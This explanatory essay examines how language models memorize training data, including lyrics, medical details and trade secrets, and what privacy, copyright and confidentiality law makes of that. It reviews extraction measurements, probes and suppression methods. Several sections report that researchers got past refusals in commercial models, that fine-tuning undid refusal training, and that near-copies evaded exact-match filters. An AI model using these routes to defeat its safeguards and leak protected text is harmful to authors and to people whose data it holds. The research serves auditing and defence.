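# When an AI model knows a fact it never states: privacy, copyright and confidentiality

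## What it means for a model to hold a fact it does not state

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, and some of the material in those documents, such as song lyrics, a person's address or a company's internal figures, can still be recovered from the finished model. The business that runs the model can often keep this material from reaching users, but removing it from the model is much harder. A model can therefore contain protected information for years without any user seeing it, and lawyers disagree about whether that should matter.

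Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. Most challenge the copying of works for training, and a growing number challenge outputs that resemble those works. Until November 2025, hardly anyone had litigated the legal status of the trained model itself. A Munich court then found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, but an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs in its training data.

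### One model, three items

A hypothetical case will help distinguish the legal regimes. A company trains a model on web text that includes three items. The first is a leaked hospital letter stating that a named patient has epilepsy. The second is the lyric of a popular song, which appears on hundreds of websites. The third is a leaked factory document stating that a manufacturer cures a coating at 214 °C, a figure its competitors would pay for.

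The company sells access to a hosted model, which customers can reach only through the company's own service. A filter on that service blocks all three items, and no user has ever seen any of them. If the company published an open-weight model instead, anyone could download, run and modify it, and they would not have to keep the filter.

### From training data to a reply

The company would publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Large models have billions of them. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. This process repeats across the whole collection. After training, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further.

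A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Lemley and Cooper's example, "cat" might get a higher probability than "moon" after "The dog barked at the". A separate rule, the decoding procedure, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Other procedures pick at random according to the probabilities, so a model with the same weights can give different replies to the same prompt.

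The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt q and a continuation a of n tokens,

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

Small differences in the probability of each token compound over a passage. If each token of a fifty-token passage has probability 0.5, the passage has less than one chance in a quadrillion of appearing. At 0.95 per token the chance is about 8%, and at 0.999 it is about 95%. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", and at each step the next token of the first Harry Potter book had by far the highest probability. The model generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages from a short snippet of the book's opening.

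Usually nobody, including the people who built the model, can point to the weights that hold a given sentence. Researchers do have a rough picture of how a model recalls a fact about a person, which *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarizes from earlier work. An early layer gathers the tokens of a name into one internal representation. Later layers act somewhat like a lookup table keyed to that representation, and a final step selects the attribute that the text calls for. In the paper's own experiments on invented biographies, small models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common, then made no progress for a while before acquiring facts about particular individuals. If the patient's diagnosis is in the example model's weights, it is probably stored as an association of this kind, spread over many numbers that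 also serve other purposes.

The model is only one part of what a customer uses. A product such as ChatGPT combines it with other software, which may screen prompts, check replies or add hidden instructions. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) compares this with Google Books, which keeps complete scans in its database but shows searchers only snippets and permanently withholds one full page in every ten. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a filter can only block what it can recognize, so the product as a whole may need to hold information about a lyric in order to withhold it.

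### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Much of the legal debate now uses Cooper and Grimmelmann's vocabulary. A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could, by any means, reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Extraction is deliberately getting the model to output such a copy. Regurgitation is any output of such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it. Memorization is thus a property that the weights acquire in training, while extraction and regurgitation happen later, when somebody runs the model.

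Two generated images show the difference between memorizing a picture and depicting a recognizable character. Given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", Stable Diffusion produced a grainy but unmistakable copy of one photograph from its training set, which is memorization. Another image generator produced a picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford. This was not memorization, because there was no such picture to copy, though the recognizable character may matter for copyright.

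If a model is given only the opening of an article and produces the rest at length and almost word for word, the rest has to come from its weights. OpenAI raised a form of the objection that if a user has to work hard to get the text out, perhaps the copying lies in the prompting. It did so after *The New York Times* sued in 2023 over near-verbatim articles in ChatGPT's output. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that one could equally "find" the newspaper in the dimensions of a toothpick, given precise enough instructions for measuring it. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer with a program that repeats whatever the user types. This program can output any article without containing it, because the user has typed in the whole text and not just the opening.

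Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that memorization as computer scientists measure it should not be used as a proxy for infringement, and that the legal assessment should be based on outputs. They liken extraction to reconstructing an image from a brain scan, where a separate step produces much of the result. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction has no such step, since the model under study generates the text itself. Their reply seems right on the technical point, but it leaves the legal point open, because a passage can be in the weights without that being unlawful.

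### Five states of a fact

With that vocabulary, one can describe the position of the letter, the lyric or the temperature much more exactly than by saying that the model "knows" it. Five states need separating:

- The item was in the training data.
- The weights encode it. Information in this state is latent knowledge, whether or not the model ever outputs it.
- Someone who tries can extract it.
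- The model outputs it in ordinary use, to people who were not looking for it.
- The weights encode it and some measure stops the output. That is suppression, and the filter in the example is one form of it.

An item can be in several of these states at once. For instance, a user who gets around the filter may still be able to extract a suppressed lyric.

A text's presence in the training data doesn't show that the model's weights encode it. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data, yet when Lemley and Cooper ran the procedure that had extracted Harry Potter, the model wrote a plausible pastiche instead. They note that successful extraction is evidence of memorization, but a failed attempt doesn't prove the model hasn't memorized the text, since another prompt or decoding procedure might have worked.

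A model can also hold knowledge that ordinary questioning does not reveal, even when the question is repeated many times. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) defines how well a model knows a fact as the share of pairs, each made of one correct and one plausible wrong answer, in which the correct answer scores higher. It compares scores based only on the model's output probabilities with scores from a simple classifier, trained on other questions to read the model's internal activity. Across three open-weight models, the classifier's scores showed 40% more knowledge on average, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to supply that right answer as a candidate, so the finding shows that the weights carry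 information about the answer but does not provide a method for extracting an answer nobody has.

The text a determined person can extract from a model is a poor guide to what ordinary users will see. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found that models produced 4 to 57 times more near-verbatim text when prompted with the opening of a training document than when prompted with everyday sentences. With no prompt at all, the models reproduced about as much as when given document openings, or more, in three of four tests, but most of it was duplicated boilerplate such as software licenses.

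When a model has been made to stop stating a fact, its weights may or may not still contain it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) divides a model mathematically into a decoder, the last stage that turns internal activity into words, and a backbone, which is everything before it. Changes to the decoder can bring the information visible in the output close to zero, but the amount left in the internal representations depends only on the backbone and stays above zero. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) uses "hidden" to describe only a model's behavior, because low direct recovery shows neither that a fact was deleted nor that it is stored intact.

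### Wording, fact and inference

Cooper and Grimmelmann's definitions concern copies of text, but the patient in the example is worried about her diagnosis being revealed. A model that outputs "she has epilepsy" reveals it even if it reproduces no sentence of the letter.

Zucchet and colleagues count remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" as memorization, and knowing the fact however it is phrased as knowledge. Each can occur without the other. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, and they stress that a model may reproduce its training sentences exactly and still fail to answer questions about them. Knowledge without memorization is also common. In the *Sandman Slim* pastiche, the model named the hero, James Stark, although the prompt did not, and it could have learned the name as easily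 from a review as from the novel.

Whether a model learns a fact or only memorizes its wording seems to depend on how varied the training text is. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) trained models on ordinary web text mixed with documents about invented events, so that no model could have seen the facts before. Bare lists of the facts improved the models' answers least, and varied documents helped more. When the invented documents made up half or all of the training mix, the models appeared to memorize the wording and learn nothing more general. These results suggest that a model is likely to memorize the wording of a lyric repeated identically on hundreds of sites. It is more likely to learn a diagnosis as a fact it can use if several documents mention it in different phrasings. One letter on its own may leave little trace of its wording or its facts.

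A model may also infer a fact that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models trained only on the outcomes of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar medical case, in which a developer removes every record about one person and retrains the model, but records of similar people remain. When a user types in that person's age and address, the model produces an accurate statement about her health. It is a stretch to say that such a model possesses her diagnosis, since it can only infer it from the details the user types in, and different details would produce a different guess.

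### What each body of law protects

Copyright protects expression, but anyone may restate the ideas and facts expressed. Only the lyric's wording is protected, so a model can say what the song is about without infringing the songwriter's copyright. The hospital letter's wording may also be protected, but a paraphrase that avoids infringing that copyright would not protect the patient's privacy.

Privacy law covers information about a person however it is worded. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...", and *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition as its starting point for memorized records. The information need not be true, since the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Models do invent personal details, and *What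 Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) notes that they do so especially when the context gives them little to go on. If the example model attached the wrong disease to the patient's name, she would still have a privacy complaint.

Confidentiality protects information that is not public. The curing temperature is a trade secret if it has value because it is secret and the manufacturer takes reasonable steps to protect it. If a trade magazine lawfully prints the figure, it is no longer a trade secret, and no filter or deletion will change that. The lyric, by contrast, stays in copyright however many people know it, and the diagnosis remains personal data even after a newspaper prints it.

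### Why possession might count

KC and colleagues ask whether a model that has memorized someone's medical records has violated that person's privacy if nobody ever extracts them. One answer is that possessing the records is itself a wrong. On this view, memorization is part of an operation on personal data that needed a legal basis from the start, whether or not the data is ever extracted. Similarly, Lemley and Cooper explain that if the weights contain a copy of a lyric in the legal sense, making the model is direct copyright infringement, and so is downloading it to another server, even if no one ever asks for the song. A filter on the model's output doesn't affect whether the weights contain a copy, though a defense such as fair use might still excuse the copying.

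The filter matters a great deal if people object to possession because of the risk of disclosure. A model full of unextracted records is then like a database that nobody has yet broken into, and the company's duty is to keep a leak unlikely. A hosted model behind a good filter could meet that duty even if an open-weight model with the same weights could not. KC and colleagues take a middle position, in which memorization needs a legal justification and the harm grows as the information becomes easier to reach or moves out of its original setting.

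A model's possession of a fact can also be evidence of an earlier wrong. A model cannot memorize a text that was never in its training data, so a recoverable lyric shows that the developer had the lyric, and a court can ask how the developer obtained it. This evidence is weaker when the fact is short and easy to guess. A full lyric would not appear by chance, but a temperature of 214 °C might, or the model might have inferred it from published work on similar coatings. A diagnosis of epilepsy could also be a lucky guess. If the developer acquired the information wrongfully, deleting the model does not undo that wrong and may destroy some of the proof.

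## How to measure what a model holds

An auditor can test whether the example model's weights encode the song lyric by typing in the opening lines and seeing whether the model produces the rest. Most products pick tokens partly at random, so the auditor learns little from a single try. The auditor needs the probability p that the model completes the passage in one try.

Because p is the product of the token probabilities, it falls quickly with length. For 50 tokens, or about 38 English words, p is about 7.7% if each token has a probability of 0.95, and 0.5% if each has a probability of 0.90. For 100 tokens at 0.90 each, p is under 0.003%.

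Anyone who has the weights can compute p without generating any text. They run the passage through the model once, read off the probability the model gave each actual next token, and multiply those probabilities. Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model usually doesn't see those probabilities, so they have to estimate p by counting successes over many tries.

### From one try to many

The standard research test gave the model a single try. Researchers took 100 tokens of known training text, prompted the model with the first 50, decoded greedily, and counted a success only if the next 50 tokens matched exactly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this test can miss text that a model reproduces readily. In one example, the correct token was the model's top choice for the first 36 tokens of the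 continuation, but only its second choice for the 37th. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there, and the output never returned to the original text. When the decoder instead sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

Their measure takes repeated tries into account. If the tries are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

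chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

| Chance of success in one try | Tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 16.2% (the passage that greedy decoding missed) | 17 |
| 7.7% (50 tokens at 0.95 each) | 38 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

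Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the observed success rates matched it.

They decline to say how many tries would make a passage "reasonably" extractable, because that depends on the information. Someone looking for a credit card number can check each candidate elsewhere, so one correct number among a thousand wrong ones may be enough. A competitor looking for the curing temperature could likewise test a few figures in its own oven. The number of users matters too. If a million people each send a prompt that has a 0.1% chance of producing the passage, about a thousand of them will get it.

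### Whole books in open-weight models

The most detailed measurements concern books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. Books3 is a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers chose half of the books at random. The other half included popular titles, obscure ones and works by writers who were suing Meta.

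One study took a 100-token window from each book, computed the probability that the model assigned to the second 50 tokens given the first 50, then moved the window forward ten characters and repeated the calculation. *The Great Gatsby* alone yields about 27,000 windows. The study counted a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires the correct tokens to average about 87% each. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation.

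By this measure, most models had memorized little of most books, but the exceptions were extreme. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Its coverage of the first Harry Potter book was about 96%, or 43% when the researchers counted only passages that the model would complete at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, the novel that the model could only pastiche, coverage stayed below 0.4% in every model. Models of similar size also differed. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while a DeepSeek model covered 4% and a Qwen model 6%. A developer therefore can't use a low average rate to show that its model lacks a particular book, nor can an author use the Harry Potter result to show that the model contains theirs.

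High coverage doesn't mean that a reader could extract the book, because each window needs 50 tokens of the real text as a prompt. A separate experiment regenerated Harry Potter from its opening words using beam search, a decoding procedure that extends several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. After the opening, the model worked only from its own output, and the result scored 0.992 for similarity to the real book, where 1 is a perfect match.

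The amount a test finds also depends on the length of the prompt. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. But some long stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* stayed below the threshold at every prompt length.

To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the same procedure on books published after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the threshold. They also tried Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. It completed four short stretches of Coates's book, including a Bible passage and a line from a Barack Obama speech, which it had probably learned from other sources.

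### Copies with small differences

Exact matching excludes copies that differ only by a missing comma, which wouldn't matter to a singer whose lyrics were reproduced. But near-copies are hard to include because there are so many of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens. Estimating their combined probability by repeated generation can take around 100,000 samples per passage.

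*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a search that keeps only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step. The program then adds up the exact probabilities of all the finished continuations that are within five token edits of the real text. The true probability is at least this sum, which takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

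Researchers used three measures to test OLMo 2 32B, an open-weight model, on Wikipedia passages from its training data. The traditional test, which counts a passage only if a single greedy attempt reproduces it exactly, found 0.61% of the passages. Counting every passage that the model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing exactly raised the figure to 1.42%, and including near-copies raised it to 2.57%. The choice of measure alone made a fourfold difference.

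The gap was wider for *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 2 70B. 1,606 passages crossed the threshold only when near-copies counted, and 1,289 of those could not appear word for word because the decoding rule allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Many of the differences were trivial. In one passage, the model tended to put a space after a dash. An audit that accepted only exact matches would find almost nothing there, although near-copies had a combined probability of 0.777.

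### Books from hosted models

Researchers outside the company can't compute p for most hosted models, so they have to rely on the models' output. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. Newer versions have since replaced all four models. The researchers measured the share of each book that appeared in order and nearly word for word, counting only matching stretches of at least 100 words.

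The best runs recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to get past those models' safeguards. Most of the other runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a control, the researchers used a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and recovered nothing from any model.

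These figures can't be used to rank the four models, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed. A low percentage can also be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words. That run ended when GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the model may have memorized later chapters too, since the refusal shows only where their procedure stopped.

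### Memorized, or just predictable

A model can produce a sentence from its training data without having memorized it, if the sentence is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens by comparing Wikipedia text from OLMo 2 32B's training data with Wikipedia text written after its training cutoff. For continuations of only ten tokens, the model reproduced the unseen text about 24% as often as the training text, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were predictions rather than memorization.

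They propose making this comparison every time. The tester computes a score, such as p, for the suspect passage and for N similar passages that the model can't have seen. The tester then calculates

(1 + the number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If the suspect passage scores higher than all 99 unseen passages, the result is 1%. A tester who accepts only results of 1% or less will wrongly report memorization at most 1% of the time, provided the unseen passages are comparable to the suspect one.

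The comparison can also reveal memorization that repeated prompting would never find. When Llama 3.1 70B was tested on 50-token passages from books, the probability threshold for memorization was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, because comparable unseen text scored even lower. At 10⁻²⁷, the correct tokens average about 29% probability each, which is high for a novel, but an attacker would need about 3 × 10²⁷ tries for a 95% chance of extracting the passage by sampling. Someone with access to the weights can show that they encode something specific about such a passage, but no customer will ever see the text by repeating that prompt. Cooper and colleagues would call a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison and is nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of queries.

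A similar comparison would help with the patient's diagnosis, which is much too short for a 50-token test. "Epilepsy" is a likely word in any sentence about a person seeing a neurologist, so the auditor could put the patient's name and a hundred invented names into the same sentence. If the model gave "epilepsy" a much higher probability with her name than with the others, its weights would probably encode something about her.

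### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not state

Sometimes the model's replies give no sign of a fact at all. The *Inside-Out* study by Gekhman and colleagues measures such cases by pairing each correct answer with each plausible wrong one. If a scoring method S assigns a number to each answer, the model's knowledge of the fact is

K = (number of pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (number of all pairs).

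K is 1 when every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. K depends on the scoring method S, so the same model can have different amounts of knowledge under different methods. The researchers say a model has hidden knowledge when a method that reads its internal activity gives a clearly higher K than every method based on output probabilities.

In one question, the researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The model usually answered "BMW", which makes an engine also called the B58. The researchers then compared each of two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones, for a total of eight pairs. The correct answer ranked higher in three pairs when they measured how likely the model was to generate each answer, and in five when they showed the model each answer and measured how likely it was to call it true. A classifier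 that used the model's internal activity ranked all eight pairs correctly, even though the model never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 answers.

The full test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For 56% of them, all 1,000 generated answers were wrong. For 7.2% of questions on average, the classifier ranked every pair correctly even though none of the generated answers was correct and the model assigned the reference answer a probability below 1%.

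The evidence is limited to three small models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, and one wording of each question. Asking a model to judge an answer brought out much of what it failed to generate, particularly in Llama, so anyone who asks the right kind of question can get some of this knowledge. Larger models may show a similar pattern. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Calderon and colleagues that frontier models are limited mainly by how well they recall facts, and less by whether they encode them.

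### Reading a model's internal activity

The classifier in *Inside-Out* is a probe, a small program trained to predict something from the long lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes text. The researchers gave the model a question with a candidate answer, and the probe predicted whether the answer was correct. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions, so it could not have learned the tested facts in training. If it ranks the right spouse first for a person who was not in those questions, the information must come from the model.

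Probes are often more accurate than the answers of the models they read. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to find the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first was consistently more accurate than the model's own answers, and the second often predicted the model's choice with more than 90% accuracy. Probes can therefore read both the right answer and the model's eventual wrong one from the same internal activity.

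But a probe may succeed without detecting knowledge of the fact. Wrong answers may differ visibly from right ones, for instance by being vaguer, and a probe can pick up on that difference. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that when models generated their own answers, a simple baseline using ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes. The paper then introduced a task without such clues, in which the model judges a statement about where an ant ends up after moving around a grid. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's output preferences 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, and the paper concludes that the model had essentially no hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues' work is less exposed to this problem than most because it compares many answers to the same question,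 but the models generated the wrong answers themselves, so those answers may still contain such clues.

A model may hold information without using it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a stronger check, in which researchers find an internal pattern that separates true statements from false ones and then alter it. If the model's output flips, the pattern affects what the model does.

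*On the Tip of the Tongue* supplies the first token of the correct answer and lets the model finish, which requires no access to the model's internals. Since any hint narrows the possibilities, the study also tries the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were equally likely beforehand. If the model completes "ep" to "epilepsy" for every patient, its answer comes from the hint rather than from knowledge of the patient.

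None of these methods shows where the information came from. *LUMOS* (2026) criticizes research on both outputs and internal activity for rarely checking what the model saw in training. Even if a probe ranked 214 °C above every other curing temperature, the figure might not have come from the leaked document. The *Inside-Out* method also needs the right answer among its candidates, so a probe is better at confirming a suspicion about the patient than at discovering a secret. Still, someone with the model's weights and a short list of diseases could use a probe and the patient's name to rank the diseases for her, and an insurer might find even that ranking useful.

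### Was it in the training data?

Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model whether a particular item was in its training data. A typical method looks for signs such as the model assigning the item a higher probability than similar text. The result is a statistical guess. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes how an attacker can use membership inference for extraction, by having the model generate a large amount of text and then picking out the parts that probably come from the training data.

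A model can be trained on a book without holding its text, as happened with *Sandman Slim*. Conversely, Phi 4 could complete the quotations from the Coates book, but that doesn't mean the book was in its training data, because the same lines appear all over the web. Even when a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, which it must have seen somewhere, the passage doesn't show which copy the developer used.

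The two kinds of evidence therefore help with different complaints. If the manufacturer wants to show that the company trained on its leaked document, membership inference is the relevant evidence, even if the model retained nothing usable. But proof that the hospital letter was in the training data doesn't show whether the model still holds the diagnosis, which is what the patient wants to know.

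### What a failed search proves

A single successful extraction proves that the model holds a passage, provided the passage is too long and distinctive to be plausibly guessed and the prompt did not supply it. If the model reproduces the lyric once from its opening line, it holds the lyric, even if a thousand earlier attempts failed.

Failures prove much less. Suppose the auditor sends the same prompt n times and never gets the lyric. If each attempt has probability p of producing it, the chance of n failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p, which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.3%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million failures.

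The bound applies only to that prompt and that way of decoding. A longer prompt might have raised p enormously, as it did for much of *Beloved*. Strict matching might have missed a near-copy with a misplaced space. In the extreme cases in *Inside-Out*, none of 1,000 generated answers was correct, although a probe could pick out the right answer. Access to the weights helps a lot, since the auditor can compute p directly, try many prompts easily and compare the results with unseen text. Even then, a low score on every prompt tried doesn't rule out a high score on another prompt.

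When an auditor tests a hosted model, the company's filter may block the lyric every time. The auditor will then count zero successes whatever p is, and the 3/n bound will apply only to the filtered service, not to the model's weights.

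## Filters and refusals, and whether a silent model is safe

The company in the example can use four forms of suppression to keep the letter, the lyric and the temperature from its customers. It can train the model to refuse, add written instructions to every conversation, block certain word sequences while the model generates text, or check each reply before the customer sees it. Only refusal training changes the weights, and it seems to leave much of the memorized text in them. Unlearning, a separate technique with its own problems, tries to remove the knowledge itself.

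### Refusal training

Chatbot developers first train a model to continue text, in a long stage called pretraining that produces a base model. They then train the base model on sample answers and on ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests. After this second stage, a model that could continue the lyric word for word may instead apologize and offer a summary of the song.

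In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured how much of various books a model would reproduce before and after the second stage. They used Llama 3.1 405B because Meta had released both versions. They measured the share of a book's words that appeared in the model's output in runs of at least five matching words. This share reached 92% in the base model and fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% after the second stage. The researchers then fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it a little further, on novels by Haruki Murakami, and the share rose again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Two French novels showed the same pattern although the fine-tuning text was all in English, so the fine-tuning can't have supplied their wording.

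A further test tried to extract *The Handmaid's Tale* from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Fine-tuning these models on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, recovered about as much of the book as fine-tuning on Murakami did. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories recovered almost no long passages. The researchers' explanation is that the models had probably seen Woolf's novels in pretraining, and that training on familiar text lets a model reproduce other text it already stores.

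The recovered text was usually less continuous than the percentages suggest. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, about three quarters of the recovered words were in runs of five to nine words. But some books were recovered in long passages. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

Refusal training works against ordinary requests. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from any of 81 books when researchers asked it to expand plot summaries. But anyone who can train the model further can undo the refusals, possibly by accident. Liu and colleagues warn that people who fine-tune a model to imitate an author's style may get that author's actual sentences without realizing it. They also cite studies in which fine-tuning on text containing personal information had a similar effect, which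 is the risk relevant to the patient.

### System instructions

A system instruction is text that the company places before the customer's prompt, such as a direction not to reproduce song lyrics. The model processes the two together. If q is the prompt, a is the lyric and s is the instruction, adding the instruction changes the probability that the model outputs the lyric from P(a | q) to P(a | s, q), which may be tiny. But the instruction doesn't change the weights, so the probability is still P(a | q) for anyone who runs the model without the instruction.

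*SCOPE* (2025) includes an instruction against verbatim copying among the protections it compares, and notes that this method depends on the model following the instruction. The company can rewrite the instruction in minutes. A business that builds a product on the model will often write its own instruction, which may not mention lyrics.

An instruction also has to stay fairly general. An instruction never to mention that the patient has epilepsy would put her diagnosis into every conversation, and the model might repeat it.

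### Blocking word sequences during generation

The company can also intervene while the model is choosing tokens. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that checks whether the next token would complete a ten-token sequence on a list drawn from the training data. If it would, the program discards that token and picks another. They stored the list as a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that holds something like a fingerprint of each sequence instead of readable text. It catches every listed sequence but occasionally blocks one that isn't on the list. It took up 1.6 gigabytes for about 800 gigabytes of training text.

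With the filter on, the models could no longer output any listed sequence, but they still produced near-copies. A model would misspell a word, change the spacing or write "&" for "and", and then continue the memorized text. In some cases the filter had changed only about one token after every ten. Ippolito and colleagues also found that earlier research had missed up to half of the memorized passages because it counted only exact copies. Their models were small by current standards, but the more recent measurements of *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 2 70B showed the same problem with exact matching in a larger model.

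To save space, the list in these experiments held only sequences that occurred at least ten times in the training data. Such a list would include the widely copied lyric but not the single hospital letter. A longer list could include the letter, but the model could still state the diagnosis in other words. Blocking the word "epilepsy" everywhere would make the model useless to people with questions about epilepsy. Exact matching therefore suits the lyric much better than the diagnosis or the temperature.

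*Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses two models instead of a list. One may have memorized protected works, and the other is a safer model that never saw them. The method limits how far the generated text can depart from what the safer model would produce. It builds on a mathematical guarantee called near access-freeness, which in its strict form is

P_protected(a | q) ≤ 2ᵏ × P_safe(a | q),

where a smaller k means stronger protection. Suppose k is 20, so that 2ᵏ is about a million. If the safer model gives a verse of the lyric a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, the protected system can't give it more than about 10⁻³⁴. No customer will ever see that verse.

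The guarantee is much weaker for short facts. The safer model might give "epilepsy" a probability of 1% in a sentence about the patient's visit to a neurologist. A million times 1% is far more than 1, so the inequality rules nothing out. A much smaller k would help, but it would also keep the protected system close to the safer model on every other subject.

Both methods operate in the software that runs the model and leave the memorizing model's weights unchanged. Lemley and Cooper point out that people who download an open-weight model can use any decoding procedure, so they can leave the block out.

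### Filtering the finished reply

A filter can also check text after the model writes it. GitHub (2023) describes a filter in its coding assistant, Copilot, that compares about 150 characters of suggested and surrounding code with an index of all the public code on GitHub's website. GitHub says Copilot cuts short or discards a reply that fails one of its checks. When Ippolito and colleagues tested an earlier version of this filter, memorized code got past it with superficial changes of style, which the model sometimes made unprompted.

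Individual users and organizations can set Copilot's filter to block matching code, or to allow it and show where it came from. Some Copilot products can't block it at all. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent that writes code on its own ignores the "Block" setting and logs the match instead. A company might therefore block matching code in its programmers' editors and still receive it from the agent.

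*Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* (jorgebalderas, 2025), a post on Microsoft's developer blog, quotes an assurance that the models behind Copilot "do not contain any code". A matching filter doesn't disprove this, because some matches are coincidences. GitHub's own example is FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that thousands of people have solved in nearly the same way. But the assurance is hard to reconcile with long, distinctive passages like those Liu and colleagues recovered from models that GitHub's competitors and partners sell.

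When Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's filter often returned an empty reply with a notice that gave "recitation" as the reason for stopping, along with the book's title and the position of the matching text. They infer that Google keeps copies of these books to compare replies against. The notice is also evidence that the model had started to reproduce the book. The filter lowered some of Gemini's scores because it kept working after the researchers fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning had weakened the refusals in the weights, but it couldn't change a filter running on Google's servers.

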